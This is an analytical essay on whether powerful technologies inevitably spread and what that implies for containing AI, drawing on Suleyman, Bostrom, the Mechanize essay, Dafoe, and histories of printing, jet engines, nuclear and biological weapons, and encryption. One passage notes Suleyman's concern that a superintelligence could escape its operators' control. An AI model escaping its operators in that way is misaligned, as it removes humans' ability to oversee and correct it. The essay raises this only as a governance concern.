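# Ambiguities in the claim that powerful technologies inevitably spread

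## The claim that powerful technologies always spread

The claim that powerful technologies always spread is a generalisation about history. Someone invents a useful thing, others copy it, the price falls, and eventually people have it nearly everywhere, despite efforts by governments or rivals to stop them. The claim matters in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), where governments and companies are deciding whether to limit who may build and use the most capable systems, for example through licences, export controls or treaties. If the claim is a law of history, such limits may look hopeless, but they may also look urgent, and people defend both conclusions from much the same history.

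### Suleyman's law and his examples

The best-known recent version comes from Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), a book on AI and synthetic biology (the design of new organisms), he and Michael Bhaskar argue that almost every foundational technology, from pickaxes and ploughs to phones and planes, becomes cheaper and easier to use and eventually spreads widely. They trace this pattern back to fire and stone tools and call it a "seemingly immutable law". A few months later, in *Containment for AI* (2024), Suleyman dropped the "almost" and applied the law to every foundational technology ever invented. He added that AI will inevitably follow the same course as the hand axe, the printing press, the engine and the internet.

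The printing press is his fullest example. In the 1440s Europe had one press, Johannes Gutenberg's in Mainz. Fifty years later it had around 1,000, or a doubling every five years. By Suleyman's count, copyists in a large medieval country such as France or Italy produced a few hundred thousand manuscripts in a century. A hundred years later each of those countries was producing about 400,000 books a year, and in the seventeenth century European printers made 500 million.

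The internal combustion engine took longer. Inventors worked on it for over a century, and by the 1870s only a few working engines existed, in German workshops. Carl Benz built the first practical car in 1885 and eight years later had sold 69. A little over a hundred years later, the world had more than two billion internal combustion engines, in everything from lawnmowers to container ships. Comparing one maker's cars with engines of every kind exaggerates the growth somewhat, but nobody disputes that engines spread. However, two cases cannot show that every technology spreads, especially when the writer chose them because they did.

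Suleyman himself discusses the obvious counterexample, nuclear weapons. No state has used one since the United States did so twice in 1945, and arsenals are well below their 1980s peak. He gives this some weight but calls nuclear weapons, at best, "a very partial and uneasy exception". He points out that states still deploy thousands of warheads, that new states keep trying to build them, and that accidents and near misses have happened since the start, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the disappearance of nuclear material from a US government employee's car in 2017. Most of this is evidence of danger rather than spread. The Cuban crisis, for example, was between two states that already had the bomb. The law predicts that nuclear weapons will become cheap, easy to use and common, and they have not.

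His evidence that AI is already following the law has a similar gap. His examples of AI in software, warehouses, medical equipment and power grids do show spread. But he also cites the growth of the largest models from millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to trillions, and a billionfold rise in the computation used to train them. Those figures measure only how far the leading developers have gone. On its own, a steep rise in the computation needed for a leading model would make it harder for a newcomer to match.

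### General-purpose technologies and waves

Suleyman and Bhaskar define "technology" in their glossary but leave "foundational" undefined. The nearest established term is general-purpose technology. According to the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, such a technology is used in many sectors, can keep improving, and makes research more productive in the sectors that adopt it. Electricity is a standard example. Factories, homes and telephone companies came to depend on it, engineers kept improving generators and motors, and each new use prompted further inventions. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) also lists steam engines, semiconductors and the internet.

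Wide use is part of what makes a technology general-purpose, so "general-purpose technologies spread" is true by definition, and no count of presses or engines could confirm or refute it. The same is true of waves in *The Coming Wave*. Suleyman and Bhaskar define a wave as the global diffusion of a generation of technology built around a new general-purpose technology, so a technology that stayed in one country would not count as a wave. Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain who reviewed the book for Strategic Studies Quarterly, finds 24 earlier general-purpose technologies in it, with the 25th now under way. The other 24 cannot show whether AI belongs on that list, because that depends on AI itself.

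In their 2024 review *AI's Wave*, for Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs also treat the wave metaphor as popular boilerplate. They write that professional historians of technology would criticise it as simplistic, but they don't name a historian or a case. The book itself gives one reason for the criticism. Suleyman and Bhaskar call expansion "the inherent nature of technology", but in the same passage they trace invention to competing inventors, academics, entrepreneurs and leaders, each with their own motives. If people's motives drive the spread, changing those motives may change the spread, a possibility the wave metaphor obscures.

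### What Suleyman means by containment

In *Technology's unintended consequences require a "containment" solution. But how?*, an excerpt from the book, Suleyman (2023) defines "containment" more loosely than the word suggests, as the ability to "control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies", whether they are still in development or already in use. He adds that in some circumstances it includes the ability to stop a technology from spreading in the first place.

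On this definition, containment is an ability, and people can have it without using all of it. A regulator who can restrict a medicine, or pull it off the market, contains that medicine in Suleyman's sense even while millions of patients take it. Spread by itself therefore does not show that containment has failed. His 2024 essay goes further in this direction, describing containment as an effort to keep AI safe and controlled without stopping it, although he wants people to remain able, "at the limit", to refuse. In the book's opening chapter, however, he describes containing the coming wave as controlling, curbing or even stopping it, and says that containment appears impossible.

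Suleyman has since used "containment" in another sense. In Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he writes that people will have to contain and align a superintelligence constantly and forever. Aligning an AI means making its goals fit those of the people it serves. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief* reports his remark to Bloomberg that containment and alignment are "red lines" for the release of such tools. In these passages, he is worried that a system will escape its operators. A company could contain all its own systems in this sense while the technology spread to every country, and a government could keep a technology in very few hands and still lose control of one of the systems.

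### Opposite conclusions from the same history

Suleyman argues that societies must contain AI because technology spreads by default, and AI will spread faster than anything before it and reach people with bad intentions. The book ends with ten steps towards containment, including safety engineering, audits, the use of choke points to gain time, government licensing and international treaties. The tension between expecting technology to spread and calling for its containment is visible in the chapter titles, the first of which is "Containment Is Not Possible" and the thirteenth "Containment Must Be Possible". Worley objects that Suleyman undermines his own appeal when he recounts how past attempts at containment largely failed, including the Ottoman Empire's restrictions on printing.

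The objection is serious if the law allows no exceptions. It is weaker if the law only describes what happens when nobody makes a determined effort to prevent spread. Suleyman also suggests this weaker reading when he calls uncontrolled proliferation the "default" of human history, and he writes in the book that he wants nothing more than for someone to prove him wrong about containment. His wording makes it hard to tell how strict he thinks the law is.

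Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, draw the opposite conclusion. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. They compare humanity to a stream flowing down into a valley, where barriers "only delay the inevitable". They cite past failures to control technology. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries but failed to curb the growth of Protestantism. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. The US government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, and its efforts collapsed within five years. Barnett and colleagues argue that people should hasten the full automation of work because it will come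 anyway and its benefits will probably far exceed its harms.

In its short form, the argument that containment is futile has four lines:

1. Powerful technologies always spread.
2. AI is a powerful technology.
3. So AI will spread.
4. So attempts to contain AI will fail.

Barnett and colleagues make a slightly weaker claim than the fourth line. They concede that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, but hold that humanity cannot forgo one that offers quick and overwhelming advantages. Someone who uses Suleyman's definition of containment could accept this and still keep most of what it covers: monitoring, limits on use, licences, and a slower arrival. That person would have to give up on shutting the technology down permanently.

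### Equivocation

The four lines form a valid deduction only if each word keeps the same meaning throughout. An argument that shifts a word's meaning commits the fallacy of equivocation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* defines this as an argument that exploits an ambiguous term by using it at least twice, first with one meaning and then with another.

Fallacy Files' *Equivocation* gives an everyday example: all banks are beside rivers; therefore the institution that holds my savings is beside a river. "Bank" can mean a riverside or a financial institution. If it means a riverside, the first statement is true but irrelevant to where anyone keeps money. If it means a financial institution, the conclusion follows, but the first statement is false, since plenty of banks are nowhere near water. The argument seems to work only when the reader switches between the two meanings.

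The trick in the argument about banks is easy to spot because the word's two meanings are so different. "Spread", "inevitable" and "technology" each have meanings that are close together, so a writer can switch between them without noticing. As the Fallacy Files entry points out, an ambiguous word does no harm on its own. The argument goes wrong when a writer uses evidence for one meaning to support a conclusion about another. A thousand printing presses in fifty years is good evidence that a machine can multiply across a continent, but it is little or no evidence that a government cannot keep a dangerous ability from a particular group for ten years.

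### Four questions the claim leaves open

Versions of the claim differ greatly in strength. Suleyman sometimes writes that "almost every" technology spreads and sometimes that every one does, and he describes the spread both as a default and as inevitable. Barnett and colleagues call the future course of civilisation fixed, but add "to a first approximation". A single technology that people successfully held back would refute a law without exceptions, but not a strong tendency.

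The claim is also vague about what spreads. Suleyman counts presses, then books, then engines, but presses and engines are machines, while books are what a machine produces. A motorist can use an engine without being able to build one, and a person can use a chatbot without having a copy of the model or the means to train another. "AI" may also refer either to whatever the best systems can do this year or to a fixed level of skill, such as enough to carry out a certain attack, and the two may not spread in the same way. Part of the history that Barnett and colleagues cite concerns independent discovery. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium, neither aware of the other. Such coincidences suggest that someone will make a given discovery once the groundwork exists, but they do not show how many others will then have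 it.

Technologies spread at very different speeds, even among the cases Suleyman chose. The printing press spread across Europe in half a century, while the engine took more than a century to spread everywhere. The National Science Board observes that a new application of a general-purpose technology can take a long time to spread, citing the gap between the steam engine's invention and its effect on economic growth. Suleyman expects AI to compress centuries of change into years or even months. He also thinks that societies can slow it for a time in some areas, and he calls the time gained "invaluable" in a passage quoted by Mitcham and Fuchs. A policy meant to delay a technology by five years can succeed even if everyone has the technology a year later.

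The claim also leaves open who gets the technology. Bhaskar and Suleyman, in their summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, write that in earlier eras most powerful technologies were limited to a small, capital-rich elite or national governments, because a steam-powered factory, an aircraft carrier or a nuclear power plant cost so much to build. They expect AI to break with that history and reach "billionaires and street hustlers" alike. This is hard to reconcile with a law that holds for every foundational technology since the pickaxe, because if access for everyone is new, the past cannot be the evidence for it. Suleyman fears the technology will reach terrorists and other people whom governments would try to keep from it, but Gutenberg's thousand presses and the two billion engines went mostly to buyers whom nobody was trying to stop.

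## What "inevitable" can mean

People who call the spread of a technology inevitable may mean any of four claims, which differ a great deal in strength:

- The default claim: the technology will spread if nobody tries to stop it.
- The resilience claim: it will probably spread despite ordinary efforts to stop it, such as export bans, licences and prosecutions.
- The completion claim: it is certain to arrive as long as research continues.
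- The fatalist claim: it is certain to arrive and spread whatever anyone does.

The default claim, that a technology will spread unless something stops it, is not an argument against trying to stop it. Ice left on a table melts, but a freezer keeps it frozen. The philosopher Nir Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, gives smartphones as an example. Over about fifteen years, Americans came to regard them as a fact of life. Then evidence emerged that phones and social media were harming teenagers' mental health, and school districts across the United States began to ban phones. Most pupils presumably still own one, so the bans did not reverse the spread of phones. But they suggest that phones had stayed in classrooms partly because few schools had tried to remove them.

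The resilience claim is about how likely attempts to hold a technology back are to fail, so a historian could test it by counting the serious attempts and seeing how many failed. Even if most did, an unusual effort, such as a treaty with inspections among all the main producers, might do better, since only the fatalist claim rules out prevention altogether.

### The completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the completion claim a careful form, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. He used it again in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them.

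He reasons that if governments stop funding a line of research and most scientists stay away from it, work in neighbouring fields will still improve instruments and general understanding. In time, somebody will reach the same capability by another route, or the neglected route will become so easy that a tiny effort is enough. On this view, funding decisions affect when people gain a capability but not, in the long run, which capabilities they end up with.

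Bostrom points out that the conjecture is not true by definition, and he describes two ways it could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of effort. Or a capability might depend on a single technology that people never develop, even though research in general continues, for example because a ban on it succeeds permanently. Anyone who cites the conjecture as proof that no ban can last is therefore assuming the point in dispute.

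Someone can also accept Bostrom's conjecture but doubt its condition, that research will continue. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged a computer warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm, and may have averted a nuclear war. Such a war would have mattered to the conjecture because it might have ended most research. Petrov's decision is therefore little evidence of what people will invent if research continues, though people cite it against the idea of a fixed technological future.

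The conjecture also covers less than readers may take from it. Bostrom writes that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it. He does not say how many people will have it, so the conjecture would hold even if one government laboratory developed a capability and locked it away. He also gives no date, so no delay could disprove the conjecture. Summaries tend to omit such limits. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, for example, extends the conjecture to all capabilities that the laws of physics allow, whereas Bostrom wrote only of important basic ones.

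### The Mechanize essay

Barnett and colleagues apply the fatalist claim to development. They write that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, "regardless of what choices we make now". Bostrom is more cautious. He allows that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might come at a very different time, or not at all.

Barnett and colleagues compare technology to a tree in which each invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on lens grinding. They argue that people discover this tree rather than design it, and their evidence is that inventors often arrive at the same thing at the same time. Besides the aluminium process, they cite the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain reportedly first ran in Germany in March 1937 and Frank Whittle in Britain a month later. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application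 for the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice of an almost identical design the same day. They quote the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who held that such multiple discoveries are the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once need explaining. Applying the idea to AI, they infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4.

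These cases are good evidence that one inventor's refusal would have changed little. If Whittle had given up, von Ohain's engine would still have flown in 1939. The cases are weaker evidence about what happens when a whole society refuses, let alone several. Bell and Gray both worked in the United States, and Whittle and von Ohain worked in Britain and Germany, which were about to go to war with each other.

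Barnett and colleagues argue that whole societies converge, using the Aztecs and the Spanish as an example. The two civilisations had developed separately for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés landed in 1519, yet both had irrigation, street grids, the concept of zero, currency, and bureaucracies that collected taxes. Barnett and colleagues also say that distant civilisations independently developed metallurgy, writing and the wheel. They compare these with the eye, which evolved separately in vertebrates and in octopuses and their relatives but took a very similar form in both. They conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

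In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, replies that the wheel is a bad example. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals. Drago doubts it, because people can push wheelbarrows, and because the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. Whichever explanation is right, a society knew of the wheel and did not put it to its most obvious use. Drago adds that many societies in Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed a state with a complex bureaucracy and solved coordination problems in other ways.

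The convergence argument also depends on how closely one compares civilisations. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had cities and armies, but only the Spanish had ships that could cross an ocean, and that difference strongly shaped what happened next. Barnett and colleagues claim only that civilisations develop "roughly" the same technologies, and rough similarity over thousands of years still allows for differences that matter greatly to the people alive at the time.

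### Failed bans, nuclear power and cloning

Barnett and colleagues then discuss attempts to control the press, British machinery and American encryption. They give the most detail on encryption. The US government classified strong encryption as a munition, prosecuted developers and promoted the Clipper Chip, which had a built-in way for the government to read messages. Encryption software spread over the internet anyway.

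These cases support the resilience claim, at least for bans of this kind. Britain acted alone while other countries wanted its machines, and the United States acted alone against software that anyone could copy. We can't infer from either case how a joint ban by all the leading producers would fare.

Barnett and colleagues respond to two apparent counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They say societies were able to restrict nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric power were available as substitutes. They consider nuclear weapons the better test because nothing else came close to their power, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit proliferation. "Many" overstates how far the weapons spread, since only nine states have them today.

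They concede that human cloning appears to be a genuine counterexample, but think it is weak evidence that people could resist a technology that brings a quick advantage. Even a fully developed cloning technology would take many decades, perhaps centuries, to give a country a meaningful competitive advantage, and cloning has been feasible for only about one human generation.

This is a reasonable answer, but it narrows the claim from roughly all technologies to those with quick, overwhelming benefits. Barnett and colleagues also concede that even these can be delayed and regulated, so their final claim is weaker than fatalism.

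Drago also notices the narrowing, and objects that the narrower claim is unfalsifiable because its defenders can call a technology's advantage decisive if people develop it and too small if they don't. This is a fair objection to judging the advantage afterwards, but someone could avoid it by estimating the advantage beforehand, as Barnett and colleagues partly do when they explain why cloning would take a long time to yield benefits. The claim could then be refuted, and advanced AI would be a hard test for it because almost everyone expects AI's advantage to be large.

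Drago's favourite example is renewable energy. For a long time it could not compete with fossil fuels, but governments and investors funded it to limit climate change, and costs fell until it could. He calls this differential technological development, deliberately speeding up some technologies relative to others so that the safer or more useful ones come first. The example shows that people can bring a technology forward, but not that they can prevent one, since coal and oil had already spread across the world before solar power became cheap. In Bostrom's terms, subsidies changed the order in which technologies arrived, which the completion conjecture allows.

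### Why invention is not the same as spread

Simultaneous discovery is evidence about whether a technology will be invented. How widely it then spreads depends on its price, the law, and whether people want it. Drago notes in passing that "diffusion is not the same as invention". The distinction deserves more attention, because most of the evidence in the Mechanize essay concerns invention.

Independent discovery does not always prevent one person from gaining legal control over who can make a technology. Two men arrived at nearly the same telephone design, but only Bell received the patent, which gave him the right to stop others from making the invention for a number of years.

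Movable type is a larger-scale example. Chinese printers had it centuries before Gutenberg, but it did not transform Chinese printing as it did Europe's. A common explanation is that a Chinese printer needed type for thousands of characters, while a European printer needed only an alphabet and punctuation. Suleyman's count of presses starts with Gutenberg. If it started in China, movable type would be much weaker evidence of rapid spread. Technologies can also disappear after they have spread. Drago cites Roman concrete, whose recipe was lost for nearly two thousand years.

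Milner and Solstad write in *Technological Change and the International System* that states overwhelmingly rely on technology invented abroad. Countries also differ in how intensively they use it, and these differences account for much of the gap in economic development between them. If technologies spread automatically once invented, such large and lasting differences would be hard to explain.

Independent invention can help a technology spread, because a government that cannot buy or steal it can try to develop it, and the history of simultaneous discovery suggests that the government may succeed. Secrecy alone is therefore a poor way to limit who has a technology. That history gives less reason to doubt plans that control something an inventor would need, such as a rare material or a specialised machine.

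### Competition as the selecting force

Barnett and colleagues base their forecast about AI mainly on competition. A human cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms at once. They expect the same to hold for nearly every job, and therefore expect companies and countries that decline full automation to lose to those that accept it.

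Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has studied this mechanism more generally. His doctoral thesis was on technological determinism, the family of views that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Opponents of determinism often say that technology merely opens a door. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Dafoe replied that military and economic competition "forces us through".

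When a new technology appears, many groups can ignore it until one group uses it and gains an advantage. The others must then adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Dafoe calls this theory military-economic adaptationism. Japan is a clear example. Its rulers had restricted contact with the outside world for two centuries when Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steam warships in 1853. Japan had to open its ports, and within about fifteen years it had a new government that set out to industrialise.

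Dafoe's theory can also explain why people adopt technologies that make their lives worse. He notes that the health and welfare of the median person probably declined between the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Farming could still spread, without anyone preferring the farmer's life, if farming societies grew faster than their neighbours and took their land.

Many sociologists and historians, known as social constructivists, reject determinism. When Dafoe began his doctorate at Cornell, his department told him that nobody serious believed it. Social constructivists study in detail how people made decisions about particular technologies. They find that inventors had competing ideas of what a bicycle or an aeroplane should be, and that no one could have known which would win. Dafoe thinks both sides can be right at different scales. Individual people decide what a bicycle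 looks like, but over centuries, competition among many societies removes the choices that put them at too great a disadvantage.

On this account, a technology spreads only if it gives its users a real advantage and rivalry between groups is strong enough that those who abstain suffer for it. Milner and Solstad add that the strength of this rivalry varies over time. They argue that the structure of the international system affects how much states compete, and that leaders speed up adoption when they fear attack or coercion by other countries. Where competition is weaker, the pressure to adopt should be weaker too.

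A country that gives up a powerful technology alone exposes itself to the pressure that Dafoe describes. A verified agreement between rivals would reduce that pressure, but only if each could trust the others to keep it, which is a demanding condition. Dafoe argues that people who want to shape history need an accurate model of the obstacles they face, so that they can work where their effort will have a lasting effect.

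Competition also gives a country that has a technology a reason to withhold it from others. Britain, for example, banned machinery exports to keep its lead. The theory by itself does not determine whether the drive to acquire a technology or the drive to withhold it will be stronger in a given case, so it explains why rivals try to obtain a powerful technology better than it explains why everyone ends up with it.

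### The idle argument

"It will spread anyway" resembles an argument that philosophers discussed more than two thousand years ago. The Roman writer Cicero reports it in *On Fate*. Its Greek name means the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would do nothing at all. A sick man reasons like this:

1. If it is fated that I will recover, I will recover whether or not I call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that I will not recover, I will not recover whether or not I call a doctor.
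3. One or the other is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher of the third century BC, believed that fate governs everything, but he denied that a sick man who is fated to recover will do so whether or not he calls a doctor. Some events, he said, are fated together. If Laius is fated to have a son, it does not follow that he will have one whether or not he sleeps with a woman. Likewise, the sick man may be fated to recover by calling a doctor. Chrysippus did allow that other events are fated on their own. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, for example, he will die on that day whatever he does.

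The word "anyway" means the same as "whether or not". Someone who expects governments to do very little about AI may correctly forecast that it will spread. To conclude that it would spread even if governments did a great deal, they would need separate evidence about determined attempts to stop a technology.

Drago turns a version of the idle argument against people who believe in inevitability. If a cause is truly inevitable, he writes, nobody needs to do anything to bring it about, yet Marx wrote a pamphlet to start the revolution he had predicted and Mechanize is recruiting engineers. Mechanize can use Chrysippus's reply, since the engineers' work may be part of how full automation comes about, and Barnett and colleagues claim only that it will come sooner with their help. But Mechanize's opponents can use the same reply, because if the choices of engineers help to determine when and how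 automation arrives, so do the choices of legislators.

Belief in inevitability can also affect whether a technology spreads. If officials give up on limits because they expect them to fail, that expectation becomes one of the reasons the technology spreads. Eisikovits notes that companies working on AI have an obvious interest in people seeing it as inevitable, because they make money from its adoption. That interest does not make the claim false, and Drago's company also stands to gain if readers accept his view.

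Finally, "inevitable" can mean that no effort can prevent something, as with human death. If the spread of AI is inevitable in this sense, Barnett and colleagues would be right that barriers can only delay it. The delay could still matter. Doctors can only delay death, but people still go to them because they care whether they die this year or in thirty years.

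## Knowing how a technology works, using it and being able to build it

A technology can spread to a country in three senses. People there may learn the principles behind it, use products made by others, or become able to make it themselves. They can learn the principles from textbooks and get the products by sale, gift or theft. Making the technology also takes equipment, suppliers and trained people, so that ability tends to come last, if at all. A historian who counts users will usually find faster spread than one who counts makers.

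### Large jet engines

School physics textbooks explain the principle of the jet engine: the engine throws air backwards and, by Newton's third law of motion, the air pushes the engine forwards. Scientific American's *Working Knowledge* explains to general readers how the modern version, the turbofan, uses a large fan at the front to send much of the air around the engine's core instead of through it. Jet engines are also widely used, and millions of people fly every day.

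Very few firms can make jet engines for large airliners. AirInsight's *Breaking Into Duopolies in Commercial Aviation* names Rolls-Royce and General Electric (GE) as the engine makers for airliners with two aisles, and Pratt & Whitney and CFM International, a joint venture between GE and the French company Safran, for those with one. That makes four companies in three countries, leaving out military engines, engines for small jets, and those that Russian firms build for Russian airliners. The Flying Engineer's 2026 list, *Jet and Aircraft Engine Manufacturers*, also has GE, Rolls-Royce and Pratt & Whitney as the big three behind current Airbus and Boeing jets.

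Isegoria's *Why it's so hard to build a jet engine* (2025) quotes the writer Brian Potter, who says the engines are hard to build because airlines want them to burn little fuel, which requires high internal pressures and temperatures, and to run for tens of thousands of hours between overhauls. According to Leeham News, a 100-gram turbine blade has to work at 1,700 °C, above the melting point of the metals in the engine, while the rotation pulls on it with a force equal to the weight of about four tonnes.

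Developing an engine costs a great deal and there are few customers, so a fifth company might lose money even if it had the skill. The small number of makers therefore does not prove that nobody else could learn. China is better evidence, because its government is willing to pay and has a strong reason to want its own engine. Liu (2026) reports in *China must solve its jet engine puzzle to challenge Airbus, Boeing* that a Chinese state company began developing one, the CJ-1000A, in 2007, and that it will be available commercially in 2030 at the earliest. According to 聯合新聞網's *陸C919國產發動機研發新進展*, a report from Taiwan, the engine has since passed most of its tests, and a source at the certifying body expects approval in 2027 or 2028.

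In the meantime, China's airliner, the C919, flies on CFM engines. Its state-owned maker, Comac, delivered 12 aircraft in 2024 and planned 75 for 2025. In May 2025 the United States suspended exports of jet engines to China during a trade dispute. It lifted the ban within weeks, but Comac delivered only 15 aircraft that year, and Liu links the shortfall to the ban. China could use the engines only as long as another government allowed it.

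Many engineering firms could probably build engines as good as Whittle's and von Ohain's now, but only a few can make one that an airline would buy. Whittle and von Ohain invented the jet engine at nearly the same time in the 1930s, but we can't infer from this how long a newcomer will need to become one of those few firms.

### Skill that nobody can write down

Part of the difficulty of making such things is that some of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and from other people, and which written instructions do not convey. Most people who can ride a bicycle could not say exactly how they do it, and nobody teaches a child to ride with a list of instructions. Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi as saying that people can store, copy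 and pass on explicit knowledge without meeting.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the history of the bomb and interviews with its designers to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to making it. In 1943 the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos, because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

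Explicit knowledge of the atomic bomb's design spread quickly. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for the Soviet Union, gave its agents a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave the work top priority, but they took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also set out to copy it. Although several British scientists had worked on the original, the British project took longer than the wartime American project and produced a noticeably different design.

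These delays reflect more than missing skill, since both countries also had to produce the nuclear material. That took a massive effort in the war-damaged Soviet Union, as Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* The interviews are more direct evidence. By the 1990s American designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but designers at Los Alamos and its sister laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, insisted that the programs did not remove the need for human judgement. The country had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling as people retired.

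MacKenzie and Spinardi challenged the saying that nobody can uninvent the bomb, concluding that people could do so in a qualified sense. If the designers died without training successors, the textbooks would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to go through something like the original process of invention again. However, MacKenzie and Spinardi found nothing to rule out the possibility that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly, and they thought South Africa had to some extent done this.

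The history they describe is better evidence that a lack of skill delays the building of nuclear weapons than that it prevents it. The Soviet Union and Britain both lacked some of the skill at first, and both acquired it within a few years. In their account, Iraq had not solved the problems by the time it lost the Gulf War in 1991, but the war cut its programme short, so nobody knows how long it would have needed.

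### Passing on skills inside weapons programmes

The Soviet and British bomb-makers were trying to learn from people who did not want to teach them everything, or anything at all. Research on biological weapons covers cases in which both sides wanted the skill to be passed on. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) studied programmes in the United States, the Soviet Union and South Africa, and that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She concluded that having the right information and experts did not guarantee success, and that much depended on how managers organised the work and whether people could talk to and learn from one another.

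The clearest example in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* is a transfer between two Soviet sites. The government wanted a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, to produce an anthrax weapon that an institute in Russia had developed. The plant received extensive written procedures and samples but could not do the work until a team from the institute came and worked alongside its staff. The team filled the gaps in the staff's knowledge, but adapting the procedures to the site took three more years. The whole transfer took five years, and the result differed from the original.

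She gives several reasons why documents are not enough. Some skill belongs to individuals, who may not notice which details of how they work matter. Some belongs to a team as a whole, and part of it disappears when the team breaks up. Some lies in an organisation's habits, such as whether junior staff can report a failure. An organisation can also lose skills it already has. In a scholarly discussion of her book (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*), the historian of science Alex Spelling recalls one of its cases. In the early 2000s the US government tried to resume production of a material for its Trident missiles and ran into trouble and rising costs, because many of the specialists had retired.

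Secrecy makes it harder to turn knowledge of a technology into the ability to build it. A covert programme has to keep its people apart and limit what each one knows, which prevents them from learning from one another. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects the effect to be strong in small groups too. Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed even though the group had money, a stable base and a more state-like organisation than most terrorist groups.

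In the same discussion the political scientist Alexander Montgomery asked why governments should not simply let hostile groups waste their money on such weapons if the weapons are so difficult to make. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that they are very difficult but not impossible to make, as the American and Soviet programmes had shown, and that "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another". She therefore does not regard tacit knowledge as a substitute for controls. She favours export controls and inspections partly because they disrupt learning, since a programme that has to move its equipment, or make do with parts that do not fit together, has to solve many of its problems again.

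In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) think that this emphasis on tacit knowledge creates a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined individual can sometimes acquire a difficult practical skill. It shows less about how often people fail, because those who try and give up seldom become known. Chemistry also doesn't involve keeping organisms alive, which is where Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds much of the difficulty. Even so, a single success can do great harm.

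### Britain's bans on machines and emigrants

Skill that nobody can write down can still spread easily, because skilled workers take it with them when they move. Britain tried to keep its textile industry to itself by restricting the export of textile machinery from the 1770s and forbidding skilled workers to emigrate. Barnett and colleagues mention that smugglers took the designs abroad, but the workers who emigrated anyway mattered at least as much.

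Samuel Slater is the best-known of the skilled workers who left Britain despite its ban on their emigration. He had served an apprenticeship in a Derbyshire cotton mill that used Richard Arkwright's spinning machines. In 1789 he sailed to the United States, by the usual account posing as a farm worker and carrying no drawings. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, already had some spinning machines, but nobody there could make them work properly. Slater rebuilt them from memory, and by the end of 1790 they were running. Parliament ended its ban on emigration in 1824 and its ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

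Slater's case supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's point about skill, since Brown had the machines but could not use them until someone who knew how arrived. It also shows the weakness of a policy that relies on skill staying at home, because customs officers can search a ship for a spinning machine but cannot see what a passenger has learned. The technology still took about twenty years to cross the Atlantic after Arkwright's patent of 1769. It is hard to say how much of that delay the bans caused, because American manufacturers had other reasons to be behind.

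### Encryption in the 1990s

The US government's attempt to restrict strong encryption failed for a different reason. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recall that the government criminally investigated a programmer under the Arms Export Control Act for releasing encryption software. The programmer was Philip Zimmermann, whose program PGP let ordinary people encrypt their email. The government closed the case in 1996 without charging him. Protesters printed the source code of the encryption method RSA on T-shirts.

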